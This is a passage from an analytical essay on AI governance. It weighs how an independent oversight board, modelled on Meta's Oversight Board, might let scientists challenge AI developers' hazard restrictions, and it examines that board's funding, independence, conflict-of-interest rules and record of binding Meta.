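Someone who accepts all four claims might still prefer a law, because it can bind every developer in a country, while a voluntary board binds only the companies that sign up. Developers themselves have asked for some legislation. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government. These duties address the danger of releasing too much, and would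 give no remedy to a scientist whose access to knowledge is too restricted.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies training models to secretly distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). Fable 5's limit was also secret, but its stated aim was not political, so a rule about ideology probably would not have covered it.

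A more ambitious alternative is for public institutions to write the rules. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, suggests that legislatures, regulators or recognised professional bodies could adopt the rules a model follows, publish them with reasons and amend them through public procedures. A learned society could then help draft the hazard criteria instead of objecting afterwards. But Abiri's scheme depends on publishing the rules, which is a problem when a rule's exact wording might help an attacker.

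Legislation is also slow. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call it necessary but insufficient, because companies have usually moved on to new technology by the time lawmakers respond to the old. Both are members of Meta's Oversight Board and are obviously attached to its model. However, the history of older industries gives some support for starting with a voluntary body. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out that banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and only later became binding by statute.

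### A board that changes nothing

Review might also make a developer look accountable while its rules stay the same. Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing". He argues that court-like procedures, such as those of Meta's board, can justify how a company applies its rules but not why it should hold such power in the first place. A developer could refer virologists' complaints to a distinguished board without changing its rules.

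Kenji Yoshino also worried about becoming a "heat shield" for Meta before joining its board. In the discussion with Frazier and colleagues, Yoshino said there was no evidence that the board had protected Meta from regulation, and cited the EU's Digital Services Act as a law it had not slowed. Yoshino also thought the fair comparison was with having no board. This is a reasonable answer about legislation, but it comes from a board member, and one law cannot show how much pressure the board has taken off Meta elsewhere.

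Kate Klonick, a law scholar who watched the board's creation from inside Meta, added that senior staff who had once tried to kill it had come to value it. She thinks this is partly because the board does difficult thinking for Meta's policy team. Supporters can take this as a sign that the board has influence, though a sceptic might suspect that Meta finds it convenient.

Advisory boards have failed more openly. As Schuett and colleagues recount, Google closed an external advisory council a week after announcing it, following objections to some of its members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. They had no power to stop the plan, so resigning was probably the strongest protest they could make.

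Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, to distinguish real control from the appearance of it, an organisation should publish how many of its decisions people had challenged and how many it had changed as a result. They consider the second number the most revealing. They also treat a power to stop something as only a claim until someone has used or tested it. For hazard criteria, the number of changes would need careful interpretation, because a developer with sound rules should win most challenges. But if a board heard dozens of cases from several fields over some years and no rule ever changed, scientists would have good reason to stop bringing them.

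### The proposals

Yoshino and Lemos offer the fullest plan for a board. They want AI companies to set up independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish reasoned opinions on whether the company has followed its stated values. Members would come from many parts of the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The company could not take back the board's funding. It would commit itself to carrying out the board's binding decisions. It could decline advisory recommendations but would have to answer them in public.

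Such a body would also need standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience. Yoshino and Lemos suggest a charter, a constitution or international human rights law. Human rights law protects the right to seek and receive information, which would give a scientist whose request was refused a starting point for an appeal. But it does not specify which virology questions are too dangerous to answer, so a scientific board would also need technical standards.

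Yoshino and Lemos also cite Suzanne Nossel, another member of Meta's board, who objects that the constitution Anthropic has published for Claude has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. This constitution sets out principles for the main model and is separate from the biology classifier's unpublished one. If it recognised users' rights and had an enforcement mechanism, a scientist might at least be able to argue that a restriction broke Anthropic's own principles.

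A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* for a "third way" between corporate self-regulation and state enforcement, combining oversight boards with watchdog groups, academic labs and councils of users. The author thinks waiting for individual cases would be too slow for AI, so an oversight body should be able to issue guidance before harm occurs, which amounts to criteria review. The author, a lawyer, also wants fewer lawyers on Meta's board and recommends that AI oversight bodies include engineers and public health specialists, a mix that would suit scientific disputes much better.

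The Oversight Board has asked AI companies to tell users when law, company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal, and to identify the restriction. Taken literally, this request would cover a block on biology content, although the board tested only political speech. In *An Export We Don't Want*, the board also called for continuing oversight by independent experts. Its co-chairs have urged all platforms to accept some form of independent oversight (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*).

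Schuett and colleagues come closest to discussing scientific knowledge. They list six possible roles for an ethics board, including advising the directors, protecting whistleblowers and overseeing the release of models and research. In that last role, a board could write the company's policy on information that might be dangerous if it spread. But the aim is to reduce the risk from what the company releases, and none of the six roles involves hearing appeals from users.

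None of these proposals would explicitly let scientists contest what a developer treats as dangerous knowledge. Yoshino and Lemos mention biological weapons as a reason for stronger oversight, but do not discuss researchers who lose access because of the safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on who can stop an AI system, whereas a virologist whose question was blocked wants it to answer. Their demand for a named person behind each decision would still help that virologist, who currently cannot find out who wrote the rule.

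### How companies have responded

Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported in July that no company besides Meta had publicly expressed interest in working with the Oversight Board, which has no formal way to influence the developers it tested. Yoshino recalled approaching other technology companies and having "one door slammed in our face after another". The companies worried about confidentiality, saw the board as too closely tied to Meta, and could read its published opinions without paying for them.

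Yoshino would now prefer boards that several companies fund from the start, and more than one board so that none becomes too powerful. Shared boards would particularly help scientists such as toxicologists, who could challenge a common restriction once instead of at every developer. Schuett and colleagues also see advantages in an external board that serves several companies and builds up expertise, but they expect few companies to agree to one, since a board with binding powers would reduce the companies' own power.

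Developers already have some outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of 12 developers with a clear oversight body beyond its board of directors, and ten of the others scored zero on that measure. The body is presumably Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos consider the trust a real innovation but object that its governing agreement is secret and its trustees serve only one-year terms. The trust is also a tool of corporate governance, with no evident role in hearing users' complaints.

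According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. These evaluators could audit hazard criteria if their instructions included it. But Rosenbacke and colleagues say that at most laboratories an outsider can still only "ask, warn or publish".

Yoshino expects AI companies to create real oversight boards only after a disaster, as Meta did when it was in crisis over privacy and its role in violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Starting this way would be unfortunate for science, because a biological attack would cause an immediate outcry for tighter restrictions, whereas a vaccine that arrived two years late because researchers lacked a good AI model would probably cause no outcry.

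## Independence and funding

A developer under pressure after a disaster could announce a review panel of respected scientists within weeks and still control most of what the panel did, without anyone involved being dishonest. The company could choose the members, decide which disputes reached them, withhold documents, or let the panel's funding run out.

Independence has at least five parts: control over money, appointments and removal, the agenda, information, and whether the body continues to exist. Meta's Oversight Board is a good test case because its governing documents are public. It does well on some parts and badly on others.

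### How Meta's board is built

Meta pays into a trust. The trust owns a company that signs contracts with the Oversight Board's members, employs the board's staff and pays its bills. Three to six individual trustees run the trust and manage the company. The board's co-chairs joined them in managing the company in 2025. The trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2026) and the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) divide control roughly as follows.

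| | What protects the board | What Meta still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Meta cannot take back what it has paid in | Whether to pay any more |
| Appointments and removal | The board nominates its own members, who lose their seats early only for breaking the code of conduct | Who the trustees are, and they can reject nominees |
| Agenda | The board picks its cases | Which products and types of decision the board may review |
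| Information | Meta must supply a basic file on each case | Whether to grant most requests for more |
| Existence | Meta cannot revoke the trust or rewrite the board's charter alone | Whether the trust may set up new bodies |

Individual members of Meta's board are well protected. A committee of the board screens candidates, the whole board votes, and the trustees have 30 days to appoint or reject the board's choice. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, and renewal is automatic if they have done the work in their contract. A member who rules against Meta therefore doesn't need the company's goodwill to keep the seat. Meta also says that its employees, their spouses and its former employees cannot join.

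The trustees are more exposed to Meta's influence. Meta appoints them and names their chair. It can also tell a trustee to resign, with or without cause, in the last six months of any term or in what appears to be the first twelve months of a renewed one. The published agreement gives this second period as "sixtwelve (612) months", which looks like an unfinished edit from six to twelve. If so, Meta can remove a trustee in this way during 18 of the 36 months of a renewed term.

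The bylaws forbid trustees to interfere in cases, but trustees can reject candidates, and they approve the budget together with the co-chairs. A company could therefore make the board less outspoken over time, without interfering in any ruling, by appointing less outspoken trustees.

The board has real freedom to choose its cases, within limits set by Meta. A committee of members selects cases, the full board can overrule it, and the board may refuse a case that Meta refers. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger, private Instagram messages, marketplace listings and intellectual property disputes, among other things, unless Meta decides otherwise. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting a panel choose freely among blocks by a safety classifier while excluding data filtering. The panel would appear active but would never review the restrictions that are hardest to detect.

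The rules on information would need the most rewriting. Meta must give the board the disputed post, some facts about the user, the history of the case and the company's reasons. Meta may decline to provide more if it judges the material unnecessary, or on technical, legal, privacy or safety grounds. The safety exception causes limited harm in a dispute about a Facebook post, but in one about virology it could cover nearly everything the panel needed, including the hazard criteria.

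A board can gain access to information by persisting. Meta bars users from praising the people and organisations on its list of dangerous ones, which it long kept secret. According to a 2024 Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, the board pressed for the list, and Meta refused to publish it but eventually agreed to update the board regularly on its contents. A scientific panel should have that kind of access from the start.

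### What an irrevocable trust protects

Meta's trust is a "non-charitable purpose trust" under Delaware law, as Facebook explained in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) when it set up the trust. A purpose trust holds property for an aim, in this case running an independent review body, rather than for particular people as an ordinary trust does. Delaware suits this kind of trust because, according to Business Law Today (2019), its law lets a founder divide the trustees' roles and tailor their duties to the purpose.

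The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot respond to an unwelcome ruling by taking its money back. Even if the trustees decided that the trust's purpose had become impossible to fulfil, the remaining money would go to organisations that protect free expression, and Meta would have a say in choosing them.

Meta is not obliged to make another payment, except to top up certain insurance costs. The trustees may recommend more funding, but the agreement leaves the decision to Meta's "sole and absolute discretion". A law journal article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, describes the board as "a made-up body that exists at the whim of its creator". This description is too harsh for the years Meta has already paid for, but it is about right after that.

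### The money so far

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019, to last six years. In 2022 the Oversight Board announced a further $150 million.

Accounts of the next commitment, made in 2024, differ. Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* put it at no less than $35 million a year for three years, while a Reuters story a year later put it at $30 million a year. Both stories cite a blog post by the board. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) instead describes a single contribution of $30 million, which topped up the trust and secured the board's work through 2027.

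These figures may measure different things. If the trust still had money left from 2022, that money and a $30 million payment together could have covered spending of about $30 million a year for three years. The annual report is the better guide to how much new money arrived because it is the board's own account. If it is right, Meta's 2024 contribution was a fifth of its previous one.

The Washington Post found that in 2023 Meta privately threatened to reduce its support for its Oversight Board and pushed the board to cut costs or find other income, and that the board's administration laid off staff. Meta's director of governance denied pressing for job cuts and said the company protected the board's independence. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who has studied the board, told the paper that for the board to have power, "Meta needs to believe that it is adding value".

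In April 2025 the board sharply criticised Meta for loosening its rules on hate speech and ending fact-checking in the United States. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza told Reuters at the time that there was no reason to think Meta had "soured on the board". A year later, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly for 2026, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

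Meta replied that it had already committed to funding the board through 2028 and that nothing had changed. But Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* found that the company had paid only half of a reduced amount for that year.

On 28 May 2026, Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had provided more funding, securing the board's operations through 2028. Carozza gave no amount, but Reuters reported $13 million. It is unclear whether this includes the half that Meta had held back. At $30 million a year, $13 million would last a little over five months, so the board must have reserves or be planning to spend much less.

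Meta may have cut the board's funding because of the criticism, but it was also moving moderation work from people to software and looking for savings to pay for its AI data centres. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most, and most board members probably can't either. That uncertainty is itself a weakness, because a member who suspects that a harsh ruling might lead to colleagues losing their jobs may write a softer one, even if Meta never intended a threat.

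### Meta's veto over other clients

More clients would make the board less dependent on Meta, and Meta used to encourage it to find some. From 2020 the board's staff approached YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and others, but the Washington Post found that the companies largely turned them down. According to Engadget's source, by late 2025 some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to working with the board, and the board had begun talks with Meta about doing so.

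The board needs Meta's consent because of how the trust agreement defines its work. The trust exists to support review of content on "one or more online platforms", which may not cover a chatbot, and the agreement describes the board's task in terms of Meta's content policies. The trustees cannot amend the agreement, set up another company or move the money to a similar trust without Meta's consent. Platformer described an option in which the trust would break with Meta and create a new body to serve other technology companies, but under the agreement's wording Meta could block that too.

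As of spring 2026, Meta had not said whether it would allow the change. It has agreed to amendments before, including one that let the trust pay for a new appeals body in Europe. This change is more awkward because Meta competes with the AI companies the board would advise, and board members have for years received confidential briefings on how Meta's systems work. The board is still trying to win over developers, most recently with its open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

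Meta's worry about its secrets is reasonable, and any panel serving both Anthropic and OpenAI would face it from the start. Each developer would want assurance that panel members would not reveal its hazard criteria to a competitor. But a founding company doesn't need a veto to get that assurance. The panel's charter could admit any developer that accepts standard terms on funding and confidentiality, so the first company to sign could not keep others out.

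### Appeals bodies under European law

Appeals Centre Europe, the Ireland-based body that Meta's trust paid for, is one of the out-of-court dispute bodies created under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. These bodies are unlikely to hear a complaint about a fallback, but the way the law secures their independence is instructive.

Under Article 21, a national regulator certifies each body for up to five years and can withdraw the certificate. The body must be financially independent of both platforms and users, and may not tie its members' pay to the outcome of a case. Users choose a certified body and pay it nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses normally owes the platform nothing. The body may not charge platforms more than its costs.

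A platform cannot cut off funding to a body that criticizes it by declining to renew a grant. It also cannot choose the body's members or stop the body from taking other clients. This arrangement is a clear improvement on Meta's Oversight Board because it gives the company less control over the body's funding, appointments and existence.

Relying on fees creates its own bias, because the body needs cases and users will prefer one with a reputation for ruling in their favour. Certification and the cap on fees reduce this bias but don't remove it. Appeals Centre Europe also began with a one-off grant of money that came originally from Meta, which gives Meta much less influence than an annual grant would. Helle Thorning-Schmidt, one of the Oversight Board's co-chairs, said in 2024 that any such project would have to be fully independent of the board.

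The two models also suit different caseloads. In 2024 people sent the Oversight Board 558,235 appeals, and it issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. It looks for cases that reveal a wider problem. An Article 21 body is meant to settle individual complaints, normally within 90 days. Some of the Oversight Board's members feared that association with such routine work would damage the board's reputation for considered opinions on policy.

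In return for this independence, the European bodies cannot impose a settlement, and platforms may decline to follow their decisions. But the Act requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they carry out, so the public can see how often they refuse. A voluntary panel for AI could adopt the same rule at almost no cost.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust can choose company directors, a power that Meta's trustees lack. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in early October 2026, describes the arrangement before the company's stock market listing. The trust owns one special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. One of those four seats was vacant at the time, and the chief executive could break a tied vote.

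Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors, which gives them better protection than Meta's trustees have. Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026) reports that they added a physical scientist. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop some company decisions.

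It is harder to tell how secure the trust is. Yoshino and Lemos, who criticised its secrecy and one-year terms, also warned in July that shareholders had "little-understood powers" to override it. The LessWrong contributor found no such power in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing proposed giving the seven co-founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust would still elect most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only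 once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Since the trust does not hear users' complaints, it could help a refused virologist only indirectly. If Anthropic created a scientific panel, the trust, rather than the company's management, could appoint the panel's trustees. The people choosing the reviewers would be one step further from the people who write the hazard criteria. But they would still belong to Anthropic's structure, and a panel serving several developers would need someone else to appoint its trustees.

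### Panels that collapsed

Google's external council and Axon's ethics board, whose failures are described above, had different weaknesses. Google chose the council's members and could end the dispute over them by dissolving the council. If the council had nominated its own members and controlled its own funding, Google could not have ended the dispute that way.

Axon's board lasted much longer and knew the company well. Its weakness was that Axon decided what it reviewed, and could announce the school drone project without asking it first. Board members resigned in protest, which led Axon to pause the project. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses the people most willing to criticise it.

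Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before the policy changes of January 2025, even though that board is much better protected than a scientific panel. An AI developer could similarly rewrite its hazard criteria the week before a launch and tell its scientific panel afterwards. The panel's charter should therefore say which changes the developer must bring to the panel, and let the panel review any others on its own initiative.

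### Should interested experts sit on the panel?

Most people who know enough virology to judge restrictions on it are virologists, and many would like a model that answers their questions. Those who understand how an attacker might use that model mostly work in biosecurity, and some of them receive money from AI companies. A panel that excluded everyone with an interest would have few members who could follow the arguments.

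Meta's board could find independent experts more easily. Its code of conduct treats past or present employment at Meta, a close relative on the staff, or a legal dispute with the company as a conflict of interest, which rules out only a tiny share of the world's experts on free speech. Members must also withdraw from cases in which they have a conflict, although the board generally does not name those who withdraw.

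If a virologist on the panel works in a lab that has applied for trusted access, the virologist should not vote on that application or on one from a direct rival. There is less reason to bar the virologist from voting on the criteria for virology. A looser rule would help the virologist, but it would help thousands of others equally, and the panel includes a virologist to hear from someone who knows what the current rule prevents.

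A virologist whose lab already has access may be less neutral than one whose lab does not, though they may look more so, because the lab has an advantage while its competitors are refused. Anthropic's research credits create another conflict of interest, because someone who hopes for a second grant has a reason not to annoy the company.

Biosecurity experts also have an interest in people taking the threat seriously, whether or not a developer pays them, because their field then attracts more support. This is no worse than a virologist's interest in access, and a panel can handle both by disclosing them and balancing its membership. On a panel of nine with three virologists and three biosecurity specialists, neither group could win a vote alone.

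Payment by a developer is a more serious conflict, because one side of the dispute provides the money and can stop it. An expert with a current contract or grant from OpenAI should not vote on OpenAI's criteria, and neither should anyone who owns shares in the company. After a contract or grant ends, the expert should have to wait before voting, perhaps two or three years.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 before its release and has read Anthropic's unredacted risk assessment, so its staff probably know more about these models' biological abilities than almost anyone else outside the companies. But a tester needs the developer's cooperation even if it takes no money. The panel would lose a lot by not hearing from such people, so it could call them as witnesses, question them closely and leave the vote to others.

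Someone also has to decide what counts as a conflict of interest. Meta's trust agreement allows trustees to serve despite a disqualifying condition if the other trustees and Meta consent. A scientific panel should give the developer no part in that decision, because a company will more readily excuse a conflict that favours it. Publishing the name of every member who withdraws, and the reason, would let scientists check whether the panel applies its rules evenly.

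### Who should pay

The cost depends heavily on the kind of review. Meta's Oversight Board has received more than $280 million and published more than 200 decisions, or roughly $1.4 million per decision. This figure overstates the cost of each decision, because the board has also made over 300 policy recommendations and may not have spent all the money. Still, no plausible fee per case could fund such a board.

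Fees could fund appeals against a refusal of trusted access, where a reviewer reads one file and writes a short decision. The developer should pay the fee whichever side wins, so that the panel gains nothing by ruling for the scientist. A challenge to the criteria for a whole field might take months of expert work and come up once every few years. A panel that relied on fees for such challenges would have to charge very large sums or turn the cases away.

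An industry levy would give the panel a steadier income. If five developers contributed equally, the panel would lose a fifth of its budget when one left, whereas Meta's board could lose all its funding if Meta withdrew. Equal shares would be hard on small developers, however, and if contributions followed revenue, the panel would again depend on the one or two largest. A voluntary levy also tends to fail when the panel most needs it, because a company is most likely to leave after losing a case. A law could prevent such departures by making the levy compulsory.

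Public funding would make the panel financially independent of the developers, but dependent on a government with its own views on the subject. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a security concern in June 2026, and it also helped design the company's access programme for life scientists. A panel that relied on yearly grants from the same government might hesitate to find the rules too strict. Public research funders could more safely give learned societies money to prepare challenges.

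An endowment, which would fund a board from investment returns, would go furthest towards removing the board's dependence on the developer. Meta's trust is more like a prepaid account, which runs down until Meta refills it, though it is sometimes mistaken for an endowment. A board that spent $30 million a year would need an endowment of $750 million if it drew 4% annually. A scientific panel with part-time members and a small staff would cost far less. If it needed $5 million a year, the same rate would require $125 million, about 0.1% of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic has on hand.

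A panel that never has to ask for money can become slow or eccentric, and nobody can correct it by cutting its budget. Fixed terms for members and a published outside evaluation every few years would reduce that risk. Developers might also refuse to give so much money at once to a panel with no track record. They could begin with enough for six years, as Meta did, provided they agreed at the outset on the conditions for the remaining payments and let someone else decide whether the panel had met them.

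## Binding power: how far Meta's Oversight Board has constrained Meta

Secure funding lets a panel keep ruling against a developer, but a ruling helps a scientist only if the developer acts on it. No other body has a public record comparable to that of Meta's Oversight Board, which has ruled on Meta's decisions since January 2021. Both the Board and Meta publish accounts of how Meta responded to the rulings.

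Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings only on individual posts. For similar posts, it has promised to check whether it can feasibly apply the same ruling. The board can only make recommendations about Meta's written rules and the design and direction of its products. Meta must respond to these recommendations but may decline them.

Even the board's binding decisions depend on Meta's promise to follow them, since no law requires it to. The board's co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, say Meta has kept that promise. Most criticism of the board concerns issues beyond the individual post being reviewed.

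### How a case proceeds

One of the board's earliest cases resembles the trouble biologists had with Fable 5. Instagram's automated system removed a user's post about breast cancer symptoms because it could not tell a health message from forbidden nudity.

A user in this position must first go through Meta's own appeals procedure. Helfer and Land (2023) explain in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* that the user can then appeal to the board if they have an active account. Users who reported someone else's post can also appeal if Meta leaves it up. People without an account cannot appeal, even if a post harms them. Meta can also refer cases to the board.

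The board takes very few of these appeals. It looks for cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

Once the board chooses a case, Meta reviews the post again. In the breast cancer case, Meta restored the post and asked the board to drop the matter, arguing that there was no longer a dispute. The board refused. If it had agreed, Meta could have avoided scrutiny of any embarrassing mistake by correcting it as soon as the board chose the case.

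Board members then consider submissions from the user, Meta and the public. They test Meta's decision against the company's rules, its stated values and human rights norms. They can order Meta to restore the post, remove it or, since October 2022, put it behind a warning screen. In urgent cases the board rules within 30 days. In ordinary cases it often misses the deadlines in its bylaws, according to Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, which examines the board's work up to June 2023.

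In January 2021 the board ruled that Meta had been wrong to remove the breast cancer post. It also recommended that Meta get better at detecting text within images, tell users when software had made a decision, and let them appeal to a person. Meta had 60 days to respond publicly to these recommendations and must keep reporting on any it accepts.

Meta later introduced a new classifier for health content. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, reports that over 28 days in 2023 the classifier sent about 1,000 more breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of removing them automatically. Meta had restored the original user's post before the board ruled. The first published evidence of an improvement for other users dates from two years after the ruling, and it does not show how many of the 1,000 posts the reviewers left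 up.

### One post, and others like it

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) divides the 65 decisions from 2024 into 32 standard, two expedited and 31 summary decisions. The board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses its original decision after the board selects the case. So in nearly half of its cases that year, the board and Meta already agreed on the outcome when the board ruled.

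The board overturned Meta in 70% of cases in its first year, but it counts a case as overturned even when Meta has already admitted the mistake. In 2022, Meta did so in 32 of the 50 cases on the board's shortlist. The board is still useful in such cases, because Meta would probably never have corrected these mistakes otherwise. Douek compares this work to auditing and distinguishes it from making Meta change its mind. The overturn rate also doesn't show how often Meta errs in general, because the board deliberately picks difficult cases.

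In 2022 the board received about 3,500 appeals a day. In the last quarter of that year Meta acted against about 35.6 million pieces of content a day, or roughly 10,000 for every appeal to the board. About 2.5% of users who appealed to Meta went on to appeal to the board.

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body that Meta's trust helped to start, is built to handle far more cases than the Oversight Board. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. However, platforms are free to ignore its decisions. Users therefore have a realistic chance of getting an advisory ruling from the Centre but only a tiny chance of getting a binding one from the Board.

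Because the board decides so few cases, its binding power matters mainly if Meta applies each ruling to similar posts. The charter covers "identical content with parallel context", and Meta decides whether it is feasible to treat such content the same way. Douek found that by early 2024 neither Meta nor the board had published any account of how widely Meta had done this. In June 2023 the board announced that it would pay special attention to the matter in a Brazilian case, but did not say how.

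Meta keeps banks of forbidden images, and its software removes every copy it finds. In one case, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank, so the mistake affected every user who posted it. Once the board selected the case, Meta admitted the mistake and reversed its decision. The board recommended that Meta reassess images when many users successfully appeal their removal, and quickly take any that break no rule out of the banks. Meta set up a team to manage the banks and a system that looks for sudden spikes in mistaken removals.

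Most cases are harder to generalise from because the context differs, and the board's reasoning does not always help. Douek compares three rulings on warning screens. The board approved a screen over a video of a wounded person in Sudan. Five months later it rejected one over a picture of a body in Ukraine, and it then approved one over a video of Armenian prisoners of war. There may be good reasons for the differences, such as how graphic the images were. But the board did not discuss the Sudan ruling in the Ukrainian case. In the Armenian case it said little about how to reconcile the two earlier rulings, so a Meta moderator would have to guess how to apply the three rulings to a fourth case.

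### What the 75% includes

The board has most of its influence through recommendations. In its five-year review, it writes that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300. This overstates implementation, because the board's annual report gives almost the same figure, 74%, for recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already does.

The same report contains a more useful breakdown of 315 recommendations, as they stood on 18 August 2025.

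| Status, as judged by the board | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published evidence | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
| Done or already existing practice according to Meta, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Left unanswered or reinterpreted by Meta | 26 | 8% |

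Outsiders can check only the first two rows, which make up about a third of the total. If Meta has also done everything in the fourth row, the share rises to about half. To reach three quarters, one has to add the work in progress. (The first four rows actually come to 77%, perhaps because the board calculated its headline figure on a different date.)

Meta does finish some of the work in progress. In January 2021 the board first asked Meta to align the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had not done so three years later, but it had by early 2025. Counting that recommendation as a failure in 2024 would have been wrong, though users waited about four years for the change.

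At first the board only recorded whether Meta said it agreed with a recommendation. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the board set up a committee in July 2021 and hired a team to check what Meta had actually done. The board now states what would count as completing each recommendation and looks for evidence that Meta has done it. The board's own staff wrote the article, and they have an interest in showing that the board has influence. But their method is strict, and its results are much less flattering than the headline figure. The board could verify full or partial implementation of 27% of recommendations in December 2023 and 34% in August 2025.

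Shiffman and colleagues also found that about half of the verified changes were to Meta's written rules. Changes to enforcement, meaning how software and moderators apply the rules, made up 29% of the verified changes but 47% of those still in progress. Part of this gap arises because outsiders can read a new rule but can't see Meta's error rates. Enforcement changes also take more work, often by several teams. The board can therefore show more easily that it changed Meta's written rules than that it changed how Meta treats users.

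By its own count, Meta had replied to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). It reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of recommendations. This is looser than either of the board's measures, since Meta can explore a recommendation, reject it and still have kept its commitment.

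In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta gives updates on 89 items, some of which combine similar recommendations. It marks 21 as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term work, and offers no further updates on the other two. Meta can mark an item as complete without having done what the board asked.

Two of the completed items concern CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that researchers used to follow public posts, and its replacement, the Meta Content Library. The board wanted former CrowdTangle users to get access to the new tool within three weeks of applying. To meet the board's test, Meta had to provide a full list of those users and evidence that at least 75% had got access in time. Meta refused to share the list on privacy grounds, described its new application portal and closed the item. The board also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said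 they could carry on their work with the new tool. Meta's update describes improvements and conversations with users but gives no survey result, and Meta closed that item too.

Meta labels both as implemented "in part", which is fair if the portal and the improvements are real. But Meta both failed the test and decided that the matter was finished.

### What Meta would have done anyway

Some changes that Meta credits to the board were already legal duties. In the case on Donald Trump's suspension, the board asked Meta to publish how many accounts it restricts, by region and country. Meta now considers this complete and points to the reports it must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. Those reports cover account restrictions only in EU member states, so they leave out countries such as Brazil and Nigeria. Meta relied partly on the same reports, and on one for Türkiye, to close a recommendation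 about government requests to remove posts. The board may still have helped bring about such transparency.

Meta also used to count things it was already doing as action in response to the board. After Douek criticised this, Meta created a separate category for existing work. Even so, when the board recommended more investment in digital literacy, Meta said it would keep expanding its current programmes and called the recommendation fully implemented.

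In other cases the board pointed out failings that any competent manager would want to fix. It recommended translating Facebook's rules into Punjabi, one of the world's most widely spoken languages, and found that Meta had misplaced an internal policy for three years. Douek thinks the board probably made Meta act sooner on the translation, but considers this a modest return on $280 million.

The best evidence that the board has influence of its own is that Meta made changes campaigners had sought for years without success. At the board's urging, Meta commissioned an independent review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removes a post because of a government request. Turner reports that over one year, the rate at which Meta notified users about content removed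 after formal government reports rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The board has also tried to measure its effects on users. In a policy opinion, it found that Meta was removing too many posts containing the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr". After Meta relaxed the rule, the board's analysts found that the daily number of posts using the word and receiving over 50,000 views was 19.5% higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. After Meta began allowing an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same set of accounts.

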